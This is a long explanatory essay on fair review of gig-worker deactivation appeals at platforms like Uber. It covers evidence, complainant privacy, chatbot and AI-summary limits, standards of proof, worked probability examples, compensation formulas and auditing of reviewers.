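A record may confirm only part of a complaint. Khan also faced an earlier complaint, from August 2024, that he had offered a customer money for a kiss and refused to leave. Uber's trip data showed that he had spent about five minutes at the drop-off point, which Fairlie called quite uncommon. The Commission accepted that this supported the complaint, but noted that the data could not show what anyone had said. It found "very much on balance" that he had done what the customer described. It did not find the 2025 complaint proven, because Uber had only one message from the customer.

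A worker's own report can help in a similar way. Three Uber passengers in South Australia accused their driver, Mohammad Hotak, of threatening them with a baseball bat. *Uber to pay for unfair deactivation of SA driver* (Neilson, 2025) reports that Hotak denied having a weapon and alleged that the passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in the car. A union leader's column in Owner Driver adds that he had reported the incident to the police and Uber. Such a report does not prove the driver's version, but if he made it before he knew about the complaint, it is harder to dismiss as an excuse he invented later.

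Uber also checks the history of customers who complain. It says it identifies people who make reports to get refunds, and disregards their allegations in decisions about accounts. Neither of Khan's accusers had such a history. The Commission gave this some weight, but pointed out that even a dishonest complainant has no such history when they first complain.

The reviewer should show the worker any new evidence that could affect the result. Uber never told Khan about the five minutes, so he could not explain them. He might have been waiting for the customer to come to the door, or he might have had no explanation, which would also have been informative. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber's NEW Deactivation Policies* (2026), a newsletter for drivers, reports that Lyft accepts dashcam footage and photos but typically allows one appeal and then emails a final decision. Under that process, the driver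 cannot respond to anything the reviewer finds after the appeal is submitted. One more opportunity to respond, with a deadline of a few days, would usually be enough.

### Protecting complainants and fraud detection

Uber had a serious reason for telling Khan so little. Fairlie said that agents are very protective of complainants because couriers deliver to people's homes and might retaliate. A customer who fears being identified to the courier may not report the next incident.

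Australia's deactivation code lets a platform withhold information about a person if it reasonably considers that disclosure may put their safety or security at risk. The Commission held that this exception does not cover privacy in general. It also said that Uber could adopt a policy of never asking customers for evidence, but that this might affect how well it could prove its case.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by separating the allegation from the complainant's identity. A courier needs to know what he allegedly said or did and roughly when, but not the customer's name, address or photo. The company could have told Khan that the complaint concerned questions about being alone, asked late at night, without telling him which house it came from.

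Partial disclosure can still reveal the complainant. A courier who did ask the questions will probably remember whom he asked, and an innocent one may work out who complained from a short list of deliveries. Correcting his guesses one by one could also reveal the complainant, because he could name each delivery until the agent stopped saying no. It is safer to describe the alleged behaviour once and tell him if his answer concerns a different event.

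If even this description would be dangerous, the company could give the details to a union representative who agrees not to pass on anything identifying. Privacy International proposes confidential access to information about algorithms under collective agreements, and the same arrangement could work for complaints. The representative could suggest questions for the reviewer to ask the customer. This is a weaker safeguard than letting the worker answer directly, because the representative was not there and may miss details the worker would recognise.

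When a company suspects fraud, it can tell the worker which event raised the suspicion without revealing how it was detected. For example, a courier who is told that his phone appeared to move eight kilometres in one minute at 7.42pm can respond without knowing how the software distinguishes a fake signal from a real one.

Privacy International would go further with face checks and give workers the match percentage, the percentage required and their past results. These figures could show an honest worker that one dark photo was an exception. But exact scores after every attempt could help someone who shares an account learn which altered photos come closest to passing. A company worried about this could show the worker the rejected photo and offer a live check, while giving the scores to the reviewer and, in confidence, to the worker's representative.

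### Chatbots and AI-written summaries

Many workers now have to get past a chatbot before they can tell a person any of this. Futurism reports that deactivated Uber drivers first deal with an AI chatbot. *Driven Out By AI*, published by Action Center on Race and the Economy and based on a survey of 727 deactivated American drivers, refers to "chatbot hell" and a broken appeals process. The group campaigns against Uber's practices. Its survey can document what drivers went through, but not whether human agents would have decided their cases better.

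The workers Kumar and Narayanan interviewed found chat support useful during a job, for example to cancel an order or contact a customer, but were unhappy with it for penalties and deactivations. One worker said a chatbot did not understand his problems and responded only from the data the company had given it. The workers wanted to speak to a person and get an answer within a fixed time.

An appeal often depends on a fact that nobody foresaw, whereas a cancelled order fits a category the company knew about in advance. If the chatbot offers only "traffic", "weather" and "vehicle problem" as reasons for a delay, a courier delayed by a locked gate has to choose a wrong answer or give up.

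A chatbot can still help at the start of an appeal by taking statements at any hour and in many languages, reminding the worker to save dashcam footage, and arranging an interview. It should let workers write freely, pass their exact words to the reviewer, and connect them to a person on request. It should not close an appeal because the worker's explanation fits no category.

Companies can also have a language model summarise a long case file for the reviewer. Nobody appears to have published a test of such summaries in worker appeals, but Khan's first call shows what one could leave out. A model might write, "Driver denies misconduct and states that the customer was intoxicated and aggressive." This would summarise his words fairly but omit that he had asked which delivery the complaint concerned and the agent had refused to tell him, and that he was describing a man when the complainant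 was a woman. A reviewer who read only the summary would think he had answered the complaint.

A summary can also remove signs of uncertainty. Khan said "maybe" and "I think" throughout the call because he was guessing. Without those words, his guess would look like a firm account, and Uber could hold any later change against him.

OECD's *AI-Driven Deactivation Policies at Uber and Lyft Disproportionately Harm Drivers of Color* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a related weakness. Its short opening summary, labelled "AI generated", states that automated deactivations disproportionately affect drivers of colour and people who are not native English speakers, but gives no figures and does not explain how anyone established this. That may be acceptable in a database entry that people use to find other sources, but in a case file, leaving out the basis for a claim could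 turn "a customer alleges that the driver threatened her" into "the driver threatened a customer".

A company that uses these summaries should link each statement to the message or the moment in the recording that supports it. The summary should separate allegations from established facts and list unanswered questions and unchecked records. A model can't be relied on to notice every gap, so the worker should also see the summary, with any protected details removed, and be able to correct it before the decision. For any point that could decide the case, the reviewer should check the original message or recording. The relevant part of Khan's first call would have taken only a few minutes to hear.

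## Deciding the appeal and repairing a wrong decision

A reviewer can discover that a restaurant was slow but have no power to act on it. If the company asks only whether staff followed its procedure, the reviewer may answer yes even though the courier did nothing wrong.

### Fresh review and checks of procedure

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes Australian administrative law as a guide for designing appeals against algorithmic decisions. Under that law, people can challenge government decisions through two kinds of review. In merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, the law and policy, and can replace the original decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the official decided lawfully. It cannot make a new decision, but it can order the official to decide again.

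Merits review decides the case again on all the evidence. Suppose two employees check a courier's GPS trace, as the platform requires, and close the account for stalling. The courier then obtains a kitchen record showing that the food was half an hour late. A check of procedure would uphold the closure because the employees followed the rule with the information they had. A merits reviewer has to decide whether the courier stalled, so the kitchen record can change the result.

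Checking whether a company followed the required procedure can still help a worker who never had a proper chance to respond. Seattle's deactivation law for delivery workers requires companies to give notice before most deactivations and to let workers see the supporting records. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that the office's staff have helped more than 30 workers regain access since enforcement began in January 2025. In more than 20 instances, staff made companies redo the process correctly. The company may reach the same result, but the worker gets a chance to respond to the evidence. Uber and Instacart sued to overturn the law, and in March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to block it.

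Fresh review takes longer, and the second opinion is not necessarily better than the first. Appeal courts often defer to a trial judge on the facts because the judge heard the witnesses. But in many worker appeals, whoever made the first decision didn't interview anyone, so there is little reason to defer. If the first reviewer interviewed the customer, the appeal reviewer should listen to the recording before disagreeing.

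Under Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.320*, an administrative law judge hears a ride-hailing company's appeal against a citation or civil penalty "de novo", meaning afresh. A driver who contests the loss of an income should arguably get at least as full a review.

A fresh reviewer also needs to know enough about the software to question its output. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's statistical system to evaluate teachers, and ended some of their contracts. The company refused to release its code and methodology, which it considered trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals without this information, and Lyons and colleagues report that this argument succeeded. A reviewer with no more information than the teachers had could confirm that the software produced a low score, but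 not that the teaching was poor. The reviewer would have to set the score aside and decide from other evidence, such as lesson observations.

### Who has to prove what

The company makes the accusation and holds most of the records, so it should have to prove that the worker broke a rule. Before Seattle and Washington State changed their laws, drivers had to prove their innocence and companies had no duty to investigate fairly, according to Nagaraj Rao and colleagues. Workers often can't prove their innocence. A courier who waited 34 minutes for food, for example, has no receipt showing the wait.

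The worker still has to explain what happened. Only the courier may know that the delay happened at the counter, where the printer was broken. Once the courier has given an explanation that can be checked, the company should check it. If it decides not to, it should not hold the lack of proof against the courier. Workers should have to prove a few things themselves, such as that they have renewed a driving licence, because they can do so more easily than the company.

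Some companies never have to prove the most serious accusations to an outsider. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reported that drivers could not use the agreed process if Uber had removed them for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination, or driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Uber therefore decides whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence when it chooses which category to put a case in. The agreement affected about 35,000 drivers. Uber could let the excluded drivers appeal and still remove dangerous drivers quickly and protect passengers who complain, both of which it has good reason to do.

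The standard of proof should depend on the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the worker committed the misconduct, *W* the harm of punishing an innocent worker, and *R* the harm of reinstating a guilty one. Upholding the sanction has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and reversing it has an expected harm of *p* × *R*. Upholding therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *R*).

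If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard of most civil courts. If wrongly ending someone's livelihood does four times as much harm as keeping a courier who stalled, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but we can estimate how many innocent workers would lose their jobs at different probabilities of misconduct. If a company upheld 100 dismissals that each had a 51% probability of misconduct, about 49 of those workers would be innocent. At 80%, about 20 would be.

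Allegations of violence make this harder, because reinstating a guilty driver could lead to another assault. If *R* is large enough, the formula gives a threshold below 50%, and the company would permanently ban people who probably did nothing. A company should not do this, partly because it can reduce the risk in other ways, such as requiring audio recording on trips. "More likely than not" is a sensible minimum for any punishment, with a higher standard where the worker would lose their livelihood and nobody's safety is at stake.

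A reviewer who is unsure whether the misconduct happened has reason to drop the punishment rather than compromise by replacing a dismissal with a two-week suspension. That compromise is unfair if the worker is innocent and too lenient if the worker is guilty.

### Forming a view before seeing the score

Reviewers should write down what they think happened before they see the system's score. One reason is automation bias. Another is that the software usually calculates the score from records that are also in the case file. A reviewer who finds the GPS trace suspicious and then becomes more certain because the fraud score is high has counted the same trace twice.

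After recording a provisional finding, the reviewer can look at the score. If it is surprisingly high, the reviewer should ask which data account for it. The data may show something they missed, such as a second phone on the account, which would be a good reason to change their mind. If the score reflects only the long delivery time they have already considered, it adds no new information. Dated entries for the provisional finding and the final decision also give the company evidence of what the reviewer contributed, which Uber lacked in the Amsterdam case.

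The Jobindex recruiters did best when they saw the algorithm's recommendations first, but they then ran their own search. An appeals reviewer who sees a fraud score first would have to investigate the case to do the equivalent, and the score may influence what they look for. No study of worker appeals has compared showing the score before the reviewer investigates with showing it afterward, so a company with enough cases could try both.

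### An example in odds

Suppose a platform closes a courier's account because one delivery took 52 minutes instead of the expected 18, and it believes the courier stalled on purpose. Suppose also that of every 1,000 couriers with a similar file, 800 stalled on purpose and 200 did not. The probability of misconduct is then 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

The reviewer updates the odds by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the new evidence if the courier is guilty, divided by its probability if the courier is innocent. To turn odds of *x* to 1 back into a probability, the reviewer divides *x* by *x* + 1.

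| What the reviewer does or learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds of misconduct | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads the file** | | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| **Rereads the file** | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| **Hears the courier blame the restaurant, as 90% of guilty and 90% of innocent couriers do** | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| **Gets the kitchen record, which confirms that the food was late** | 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.4 = 29% |

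The kitchen record has this effect because late food is ten times as common among the innocent couriers as among the guilty ones. It occurred for 60% of the innocent couriers (120 people) and 6% of the guilty ones (48 people). Of the 168 couriers with such a record, 48 are guilty, or about 29%.

The excuse did not change the probability, but it gave the reviewer a reason to contact the restaurant. A more detailed excuse might also count as evidence, if guilty couriers are less willing to give details that someone can check.

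The check could also have counted against the courier. If the record had shown that the food was ready on time, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.94 / 0.40, or 2.35, raising the odds of guilt to 9.4 to 1 and the probability to 90%. But if the restaurant doesn't log when food is ready, a missing record is equally likely for guilty and innocent couriers, so the probability stays at 80%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

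- The 80% must be the true share of guilty couriers among cases like this one. A fraud score of 0.8 does not mean this unless someone has investigated a sample of such cases and found that about 80% were guilty.
- The first reading must have taken in everything in the file. Rereading can change the probability if the first reader made a mistake.
- The kitchen record must be new information. If the software had already used the restaurant's ready times, the reviewer would be counting them twice.
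- The ratio of ten is invented. With a ratio of three, the probability would fall only to 57%, and with twenty it would fall to 17%.

Few reviewers will have exact figures, so a decision letter that gave the probability of guilt as 28.6% would be falsely precise. The example is more useful for planning an investigation. Before contacting anyone, the reviewer can ask which fact would be much more common if the worker were innocent than if they were guilty, and look for it first.

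### Fault and proportion

Even when the evidence proves that something happened, the reviewer still has to decide whether the worker was at fault and, if so, whether the sanction is proportionate. Circumstances can matter to each of these questions, and a reviewer who doesn't consider them separately may reject a good explanation because it is relevant to a different question from the one they have in mind.

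The reviewer should start by describing the event without blame, for example "the delivery took 52 minutes". Words such as "stalled" or "abandoned" imply fault. At this point, the reviewer should consider only circumstances that suggest the event did not occur or that someone else did it. A GPS error may have wrongly shown the courier across town, or a customer may have confused two drivers.

If the event did occur, the next issue is what the worker could reasonably have done. Stephen Normandin's deliveries were late or missing, but the gates were locked and he phoned both the customer and driver support. A courier who found the same gates locked and drove off without telling anyone would be partly at fault. The company's conduct also matters, since a courier who followed bad advice from support staff is hardly to blame for the result.

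Whether the sanction is proportionate depends on the harm done, earlier warnings, the worker's record and what the company did in similar cases. A warehouse worker who misses one shift after nine good years may deserve only a warning, and one who misses a shift a week after a final warning may deserve a heavier sanction. A good record should not excuse serious misconduct such as assault. The reviewer can also question the rule itself. Seattle's law requires a company's deactivation policies to be reasonably related to its safe and efficient operation, and a reviewer who doubts that a policy meets this test should tell whoever can change it.

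A company can allow for circumstances without making the inconsistent decisions employers worry about, by deciding which facts count as an excuse and applying that standard to everyone. If a locked gate and a call to support excuse one courier, they should excuse the next one too, whoever reviews the case.

Reviewers need a searchable record of earlier decisions that includes the reasons but not the workers' names. They should also ask every worker the same basic questions, or workers who write well will get more allowances than those who don't. The list of accepted excuses has to stay open, since nobody can foresee every obstacle. When a reviewer accepts a new excuse, a colleague can check whether the reviewer would also accept it from a worker they found less sympathetic.

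### Writing the reasons

In Australia, someone entitled to challenge a government decision can ask for a statement of reasons. Lyons and colleagues explain that it should contain the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence for those findings, and the reasons for the decision. They doubt that a complex algorithm, or a person using one, could easily produce such a statement. But a reviewer who has investigated the delivery can explain their own decision without describing how the software works.

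Suppose the kitchen record had gone against the courier. An inadequate reply might read:

> Thank you for contacting us. We have carefully reviewed your account and the information you provided. We understand that delays can happen. However, our records show activity that violates our terms, and our decision is final.

An adequate reply is longer, but not by much:

> We closed your account on 3 March, and you appealed. On 28 February, order 4471 took 52 minutes instead of about 18. You told us that the kitchen was slow. The restaurant's records show that the order was ready four minutes after you arrived, and that you left 34 minutes after that. We sent you these records, and you replied that you had stayed to finish a personal call. You did not suggest that the call was urgent, so we find that you caused the delay. This was your first breach in two years, and we have given warnings in similar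 cases, so we have replaced the closure with a warning that expires in six months. We reopened your account today, 15 March, and will pay your average earnings for the 12 days it was closed. If you disagree with this decision, you can write to Maria Lund by 29 March to ask for an outside review.

The longer letter covers the event, the fault and the sanction separately. From it, the courier can also see what to dispute if the reviewer is wrong. For example, the courier might point out that the restaurant marks food as ready when the chef starts packing it. The short letter could go to any courier about any accusation. A company can test its own letters by asking whether another worker could receive the same text.

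The instructions at the end also matter, because Lyons and colleagues list inadequate explanations and too little information about how to appeal among the failures that prevent people from contesting algorithmic decisions.

A reviewer should record the findings before choosing the outcome. Someone who decides first can usually find reasons afterwards, and a language model can produce a convincing letter for either result. If a company uses a model to draft letters, the model should work only from the reviewer's recorded findings, and the reviewer should check that the letter contains no others.

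### Work and pay during the appeal

Under the same Washington State statute, a ride-hailing company that appeals a citation or penalty also does not have to comply with it until the appeal is over. Deactivated drivers, however, usually lose their income before anyone hears their case.

When nobody's safety is at risk, a worker should normally be able to keep working until the appeal ends. If the accusation concerns late deliveries, a few more would do less harm than leaving the worker without income for several weeks. It is less clear that a worker suspected of fraud should keep working, because a guilty worker could go on taking money. The company could limit its losses by holding back disputed payments or checking the worker's identity before each shift.

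An allegation of assault or drunk driving may justify an immediate suspension. The standard of proof can be lower than for permanent removal because a short suspension does less harm. Suppose that wrongly suspending an innocent driver for ten days with pay does a quarter of the harm of letting a guilty one carry passengers during that time. Suspension is then justified if the probability of guilt is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. This calculation holds only if the suspension is short. The company should set an end date and require a named person to give a reason for any extension, because a "temporary" suspension that lasts three months does much of the same damage as a dismissal.

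Paying suspended workers gives the company a reason to investigate quickly. Suspending a driver who averages $120 a day for ten days would cost the company $1,200. However, some of this money goes to people who turn out to be guilty. Paying only those whom the review clears would avoid that, but it would not help an innocent driver pay the rent during the review. A company could pay part of the worker's average earnings immediately and the rest on reinstatement.

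Short suspensions may escape review. *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, a page from Washington's state labour department (L&I), lists blocks of three or more consecutive days among the deactivations eligible for appeal. A driver whom a platform repeatedly blocked for two days at a time might therefore have no appeal. Counting the total days lost in a month would close this gap.

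### Reinstatement and lost earnings

A worker who wins an appeal should return to the position they would have held without the mistake. For an employee, this includes the same job, shifts and seniority. A platform worker may also need their old ranking restored. If the app lowers the priority of couriers who have not worked recently, one who was locked out for a month could return to the worst shifts. The company also has to tell the worker that their access is restored, which Uber did not do when it restored Pa Edrissa Manjang's account.

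Washington's drivers union reports that its appeals have returned more than 1,400 drivers to work and recovered about $3.5 million in lost earnings. That averages roughly $2,500 per reinstated driver, although some drivers may have received money without returning to work, or returned without receiving any.

Seattle's rules base compensation on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. The average is the total earned in those weeks divided by 84, and compensation is that average multiplied by the number of days the driver was locked out. A driver who earned $10,080 in the 12 weeks averaged $120 a day, so a 30-day deactivation would cost the company $3,600, plus interest at 12%. The 84 days include days off, which is correct because the days locked out include them too.

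This formula is simple enough that the two sides have little to argue about, but it can be wrong for a particular driver. It pays too little to someone who lost work in December after a quiet autumn, and too much to someone who lost work in January after a busy Christmas. A driver who had worked only three weeks would get a quarter of their true daily average if the company still divided by 84. The formula also does not deduct the fuel a driver saved by not driving, or add late fees on a car loan the driver could not pay. Reviewers could use the formula by default and let either side show that its figure is clearly wrong.

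### FareShare

The arithmetic is easy, but collecting the earnings data can take hours. The union's field representatives used to photograph or screenshot weekly earnings on drivers' phones, and its legal team copied the figures into a spreadsheet. If a week was missing, they might have to meet the driver again. Staff working on an old case could also confuse August of one year with August of another.

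Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare with the union to automate this work. The driver links an Uber or Lyft account, and Argyle, an outside data company, copies the trip and earnings records to a database. A member of the legal team enters the deactivation date and any reactivation date. FareShare then applies the 12-week average and the interest, and produces a report for settlement talks or arbitration. Staff can change the 12-week period and the interest rate.

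The researchers tested FareShare for three months, from 31 December 2024 to 31 March 2025. In that time, 122 users signed up with 178 accounts, because some linked both Uber and Lyft. The union's lawyers were the main users of the reports. In March 2025 the researchers visited the office, where they watched seven field representatives interview ten drivers and watched two lawyers produce reports.

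FareShare cut the time needed to collect a driver's earnings from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the time needed to write a report from two or three hours to about two minutes, a combined reduction of more than 95%. The comparison relies partly on staff estimates of how long the old method took and excludes the 2 to 24 hours it took to copy the records across. Staff saved less time than this in practice because they also kept taking screenshots, since the lawyers wanted several kinds of evidence and did not yet fully trust the new tool.

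The lawyers used the data in a way the researchers had not planned. In one case, a company had left out a trip in Vancouver, Washington, and the lawyers used the trip's coordinates to show that it had taken place. An independent copy of the records is useful in disputes about facts as well as money.

The tool failed to copy data from 35 of the 178 accounts, or about 20%. Most of the failures involved Uber accounts and errors at Argyle, and in some cases the driver had missed a button that gave the union permission to see the data. Uber's security system also emailed some drivers about a log-in from the wrong city, and they feared losing their accounts. The staff could not fix most technical problems themselves, and the lawyers gave up on the tool in some cases.

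Nagaraj Rao and colleagues published the study in a peer-reviewed journal in April 2026. Only two lawyers rated how easy FareShare was to use, and the researchers did not study drivers' views or test whether drivers received more money or received it sooner. The tool can estimate what a deactivation cost but cannot determine whether it was justified.

An employer or platform that wanted to pay what it owed would not need FareShare, because it already has the earnings records. The researchers suggest that lawmakers might have required platforms to disclose these records directly if designers of such tools had helped write the rules. Direct disclosure would also help drivers who cannot log in, since they presumably cannot link their accounts either.

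### Correcting the record and the rule

A reinstated worker can lose the job again if the mistake stays in the data. A mistaken attendance point may count towards the next warning, and a reversed fraud flag may raise the next fraud score. Old allegations can make a new one look more convincing. After a successful appeal, the company should remove the flag, undo any change to ratings or points that resulted from it, and correct the information in every other system that received it. The company can keep a separate record of the appeal for audits, as long as neither the scoring software nor reviewers can use it against the worker.

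The company should then find out why the system made the mistake. Lyons and colleagues warn that individual appeals may not reveal system-wide problems such as bias, which audits may be better at finding. An appeal can still help the company find similar mistakes. If a locked gate made a courier late, the company can look for other couriers who were late at the same address that morning and correct their records too.

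It should do this without waiting for them to appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about platforms removing their posts. In it, 245 said they had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they did not expect a reply. Workers have more to lose than a post, so more of them may appeal, but those who receive vague notices or speak little English may still give up.

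Changing the rule usually means accepting some mistakes of the opposite kind. In the invented example, the platform could stop flagging couriers when the kitchen record shows that the food was late. Of every 1,000 flags, this would remove 120 against innocent couriers and 48 against guilty ones. If a wrongful sanction is four times as harmful as a missed case of stalling, the change is clearly worthwhile. The remaining 832 flags would still include 80 against innocent couriers whose delays had nothing to do with the kitchen, and a reviewer would need to ask them about other causes.

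## Testing whether the reviews work

A company can adopt all of these procedures on paper while its reviewers approve nearly every decision. Auditors, regulators and unions who suspect this often have only the overturn rate as evidence, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. This rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers are careful.

### Why the overturn rate is not enough

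Suppose two platforms each receive 1,500 appeals and reverse 150 of them, so both report a reversal rate of 10%. At the first, 150 of the appealed decisions were wrong and the reviewers found them all. At the second, 600 were wrong and the reviewers found a quarter of them, leaving 450 workers wrongly locked out.

A low override rate may also reflect pressure on reviewers. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an example from Poland. Job centres there used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the software's decisions, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A low override rate in those offices would have been poor evidence that the software was right.

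A high rate of agreement with software is ambiguous. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could reflect careful checking or none. A high overturn rate is also ambiguous, because the original decisions may be poor, the reviewers may be thorough, or the reviewers may reinstate almost anyone who complains.

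The workers who appeal are also not a random sample of those the company punished. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes Sandra C., who delivered groceries for Shipt in Austin, Texas. Shipt emailed her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, but she thought the course would be less trouble than an appeal. Five days after she finished it, Shipt deactivated her for not taking it, and she had to take it twice more to get her account back. Because she did not appeal the lateness warning, that apparent mistake could not affect Shipt's overturn rate.

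Some guilty workers appeal because they have nothing to lose, which lowers the overturn rate. Workers with strong evidence may be the most likely to appeal, which would raise it. Estimating the share of wrong decisions therefore requires investigating cases that nobody appealed.

### Measuring what reviewers do

In its 2025 paper, EDPS calls for standard measures of human oversight but does not define them. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests some, including how often reviewers detect errors, override the system and disagree with each other. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and sets no pass mark. The measures below would suit worker appeals.

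| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Minutes per case** | Whether reviewers have time to do more than reread the file | Staff leave finished cases open on the screen |
| **Share of workers spoken to** | Whether reviewers hear the worker's side | A one-minute call counts as a conversation |
| **Share of cases with evidence from outside the system** | Whether reviewers look for facts the software lacked | Staff attach a map or weather report that has no bearing on the case |
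| **Reversals by reviewer, site and language** | Whether the outcome depends on who decides, where the worker is or how well they write | Small numbers vary by chance, and one reviewer may get the hardest cases |
| **Time to decision** | How long workers go without income | Quick rejections bring down the average |
| **Repeat errors from one rule** | Whether the company fixes the causes of mistakes | Staff record the same fault under different categories |

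An auditor can check the reported review times against the hours on the payroll. In the earlier staffing example, two reviewers had a combined 280 hours a month for 1,500 appeals, so they could not have averaged more than about 11 minutes per appeal, even if the case logs showed more.

Counting conversations is a less reliable test. Uber's two calls to Zeeshan Aslam Khan would both count, although the agent never told him which delivery the complaint was about. So the auditor also needs to listen to some recordings and check whether the worker knew what the allegation was and whether the reviewer followed up on the worker's answers.

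Evidence from outside the system is probably the most informative of these measures, because a kitchen record, for example, gives the reviewer information that the software did not have. The auditor should ask whether each piece of evidence could have changed the result. If reviewers rejected a thousand disputed appeals without ever looking outside the file, they were almost certainly just confirming what was in it.

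Comparing reviewers requires more caution. A reviewer whose true reversal rate is 10% will usually reverse between 4 and 16 of 100 appeals, so one reviewer with 5 reversals and another with 15 may be equally strict. A gap that persists over several hundred randomly assigned cases is harder to explain by chance. Comparisons between languages should also cover similar accusations, since couriers who write in one language may work in a city where the platform suspects more fraud.

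EDPS describes having two people assess the same case without seeing each other's answer. This shows how consistent they are, but the percentage of agreement can be misleading. Two reviewers who each upheld 90% of the decisions at random would still agree 82% of the time, since both would uphold 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reverse 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Reviewers could also agree on every case because they both approve whatever the software recommends.

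These measures all become less useful when managers make them targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Internal targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many staff processed notices without a proper review. A target of 20 minutes per appeal could similarly encourage reviewers to leave files open without working on them. Comparing several measures makes this easier to detect, since longer reviews should normally produce more calls or more new evidence. But even accurate figures for all six measures would only describe how reviewers worked and could not establish whether their decisions were right.

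### An invented audit

An auditor has to reinvestigate some decisions to find out whether they are right. Suppose a platform deactivates 10,000 workers in a year, 1,500 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 150 decisions. That is 10% of appeals but only 1.5% of all deactivations, and the platform could truthfully announce that 98.5% of its deactivations stood.

The auditor starts with the 8,500 workers who did not appeal. Independent investigators take 400 of their cases at random, contact the workers and check their accounts against other evidence. They find that 24 of the decisions, or 6%, were wrong. At that rate, about 510 of the 8,500 decisions would be wrong, more than three times as many as the appeals process corrected.

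A different random sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples, runs from roughly 4% to 9%, or about 350 to 750 workers. Even the low end is more than twice the number of reversals, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the appeals process misses most of the platform's mistakes. The auditor can't be as sure that the true number is close to 510.

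This range accounts only for chance differences in which cases were sampled. Some workers will have changed their phone numbers, and some restaurants will have deleted their records, so the investigators may be unable to settle every case. If they could not settle 40 of the 400 cases, the sample might contain from 24 to 64 wrong decisions, or 6% to 16%. The auditor should report unsettled cases separately, because counting them as correct would reward a company for keeping poor records.

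A sample of 400 also can't show much about small groups. If it included 20 workers who speak Amharic and the investigators found no mistakes in their cases, the true error rate for Amharic speakers could still be as high as about 14%. The EDPS recommends diverse, representative samples and closer scrutiny of high-risk cases. The auditor can draw extra cases from small groups, then give them less weight so that they don't distort the overall estimate.

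Next, the auditor tests the reviewers by giving them 100 closed cases in which a later investigation established that the deactivation was wrong, with that finding removed. The reviewers identify 35 of the mistakes. The confidence interval is about 26% to 45%, so even at the upper end they miss more than half.

Security screening uses a similar test, called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends it mainly as a way to keep people alert. The test cases in an appeals audit should likewise arrive unannounced among real ones, without delaying real workers' appeals.

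An old appeal is harder to simulate than an X-ray image because a good reviewer will want to phone the worker or the restaurant. The auditor could have colleagues play those roles, using answers from the later investigation. Otherwise the test would measure only how well reviewers read files. The score may still be too high, since cases in which somebody eventually proved a mistake are probably easier than average.

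If the reviewers also catch 35% of wrong decisions in real appeals, and all 150 reversals were correct, then about 430 of the appealed decisions were wrong (150 / 0.35) and the reviewers rejected about 280 valid appeals. The 100 test cases include only wrong deactivations, so a reviewer who reversed every decision would have caught them all. The auditor therefore also needs test cases in which the deactivation was right.

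Suppose the reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of correct decisions. If *w* is the number of wrong decisions among the 1,500 appeals, then 0.35*w* + 0.05(1,500 − *w*) = 150, which gives *w* = 250. The reviewers would then have rejected about 160 valid appeals and reinstated about 60 workers who had broken the rules. If they wrongly reversed 10% of correct decisions, they would make 150 reversals even if none of the 1,500 decisions were wrong. Testing reviewers only on wrong decisions therefore shows that they miss many mistakes, but not how many workers lost a valid appeal.

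The auditor can estimate that number more directly by investigating 200 of the 1,350 rejected appeals. If all the reversals were correct, about 41 of the 200 rejections should turn out to be wrong. With mistaken reversals at 5%, about 24 should.

The 510 unappealed mistakes are mainly a reason to improve the original decisions and the notices, since better reviewers can't help people who never appeal. The 65 missed test cases are a reason to change how the reviewers work. The auditor can check how often reviewers contacted anyone in those cases. If they rarely did, the company should give them more time or require them to make the calls. If they made the calls but still decided wrongly, they may need better training or more freedom to reverse decisions.

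The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and gives no remedy to people outside the sample. In this audit, the investigators identified 24 of the roughly 510 workers who were wrongly deactivated. The platform should reinstate those 24 and check the other workers deactivated under the same rules, as it should after a successful appeal.

### Published results

No platform appears to have published results from a test like this. The available figures come mostly from organisations with a stake in the dispute, and they differ widely because they count different workers.

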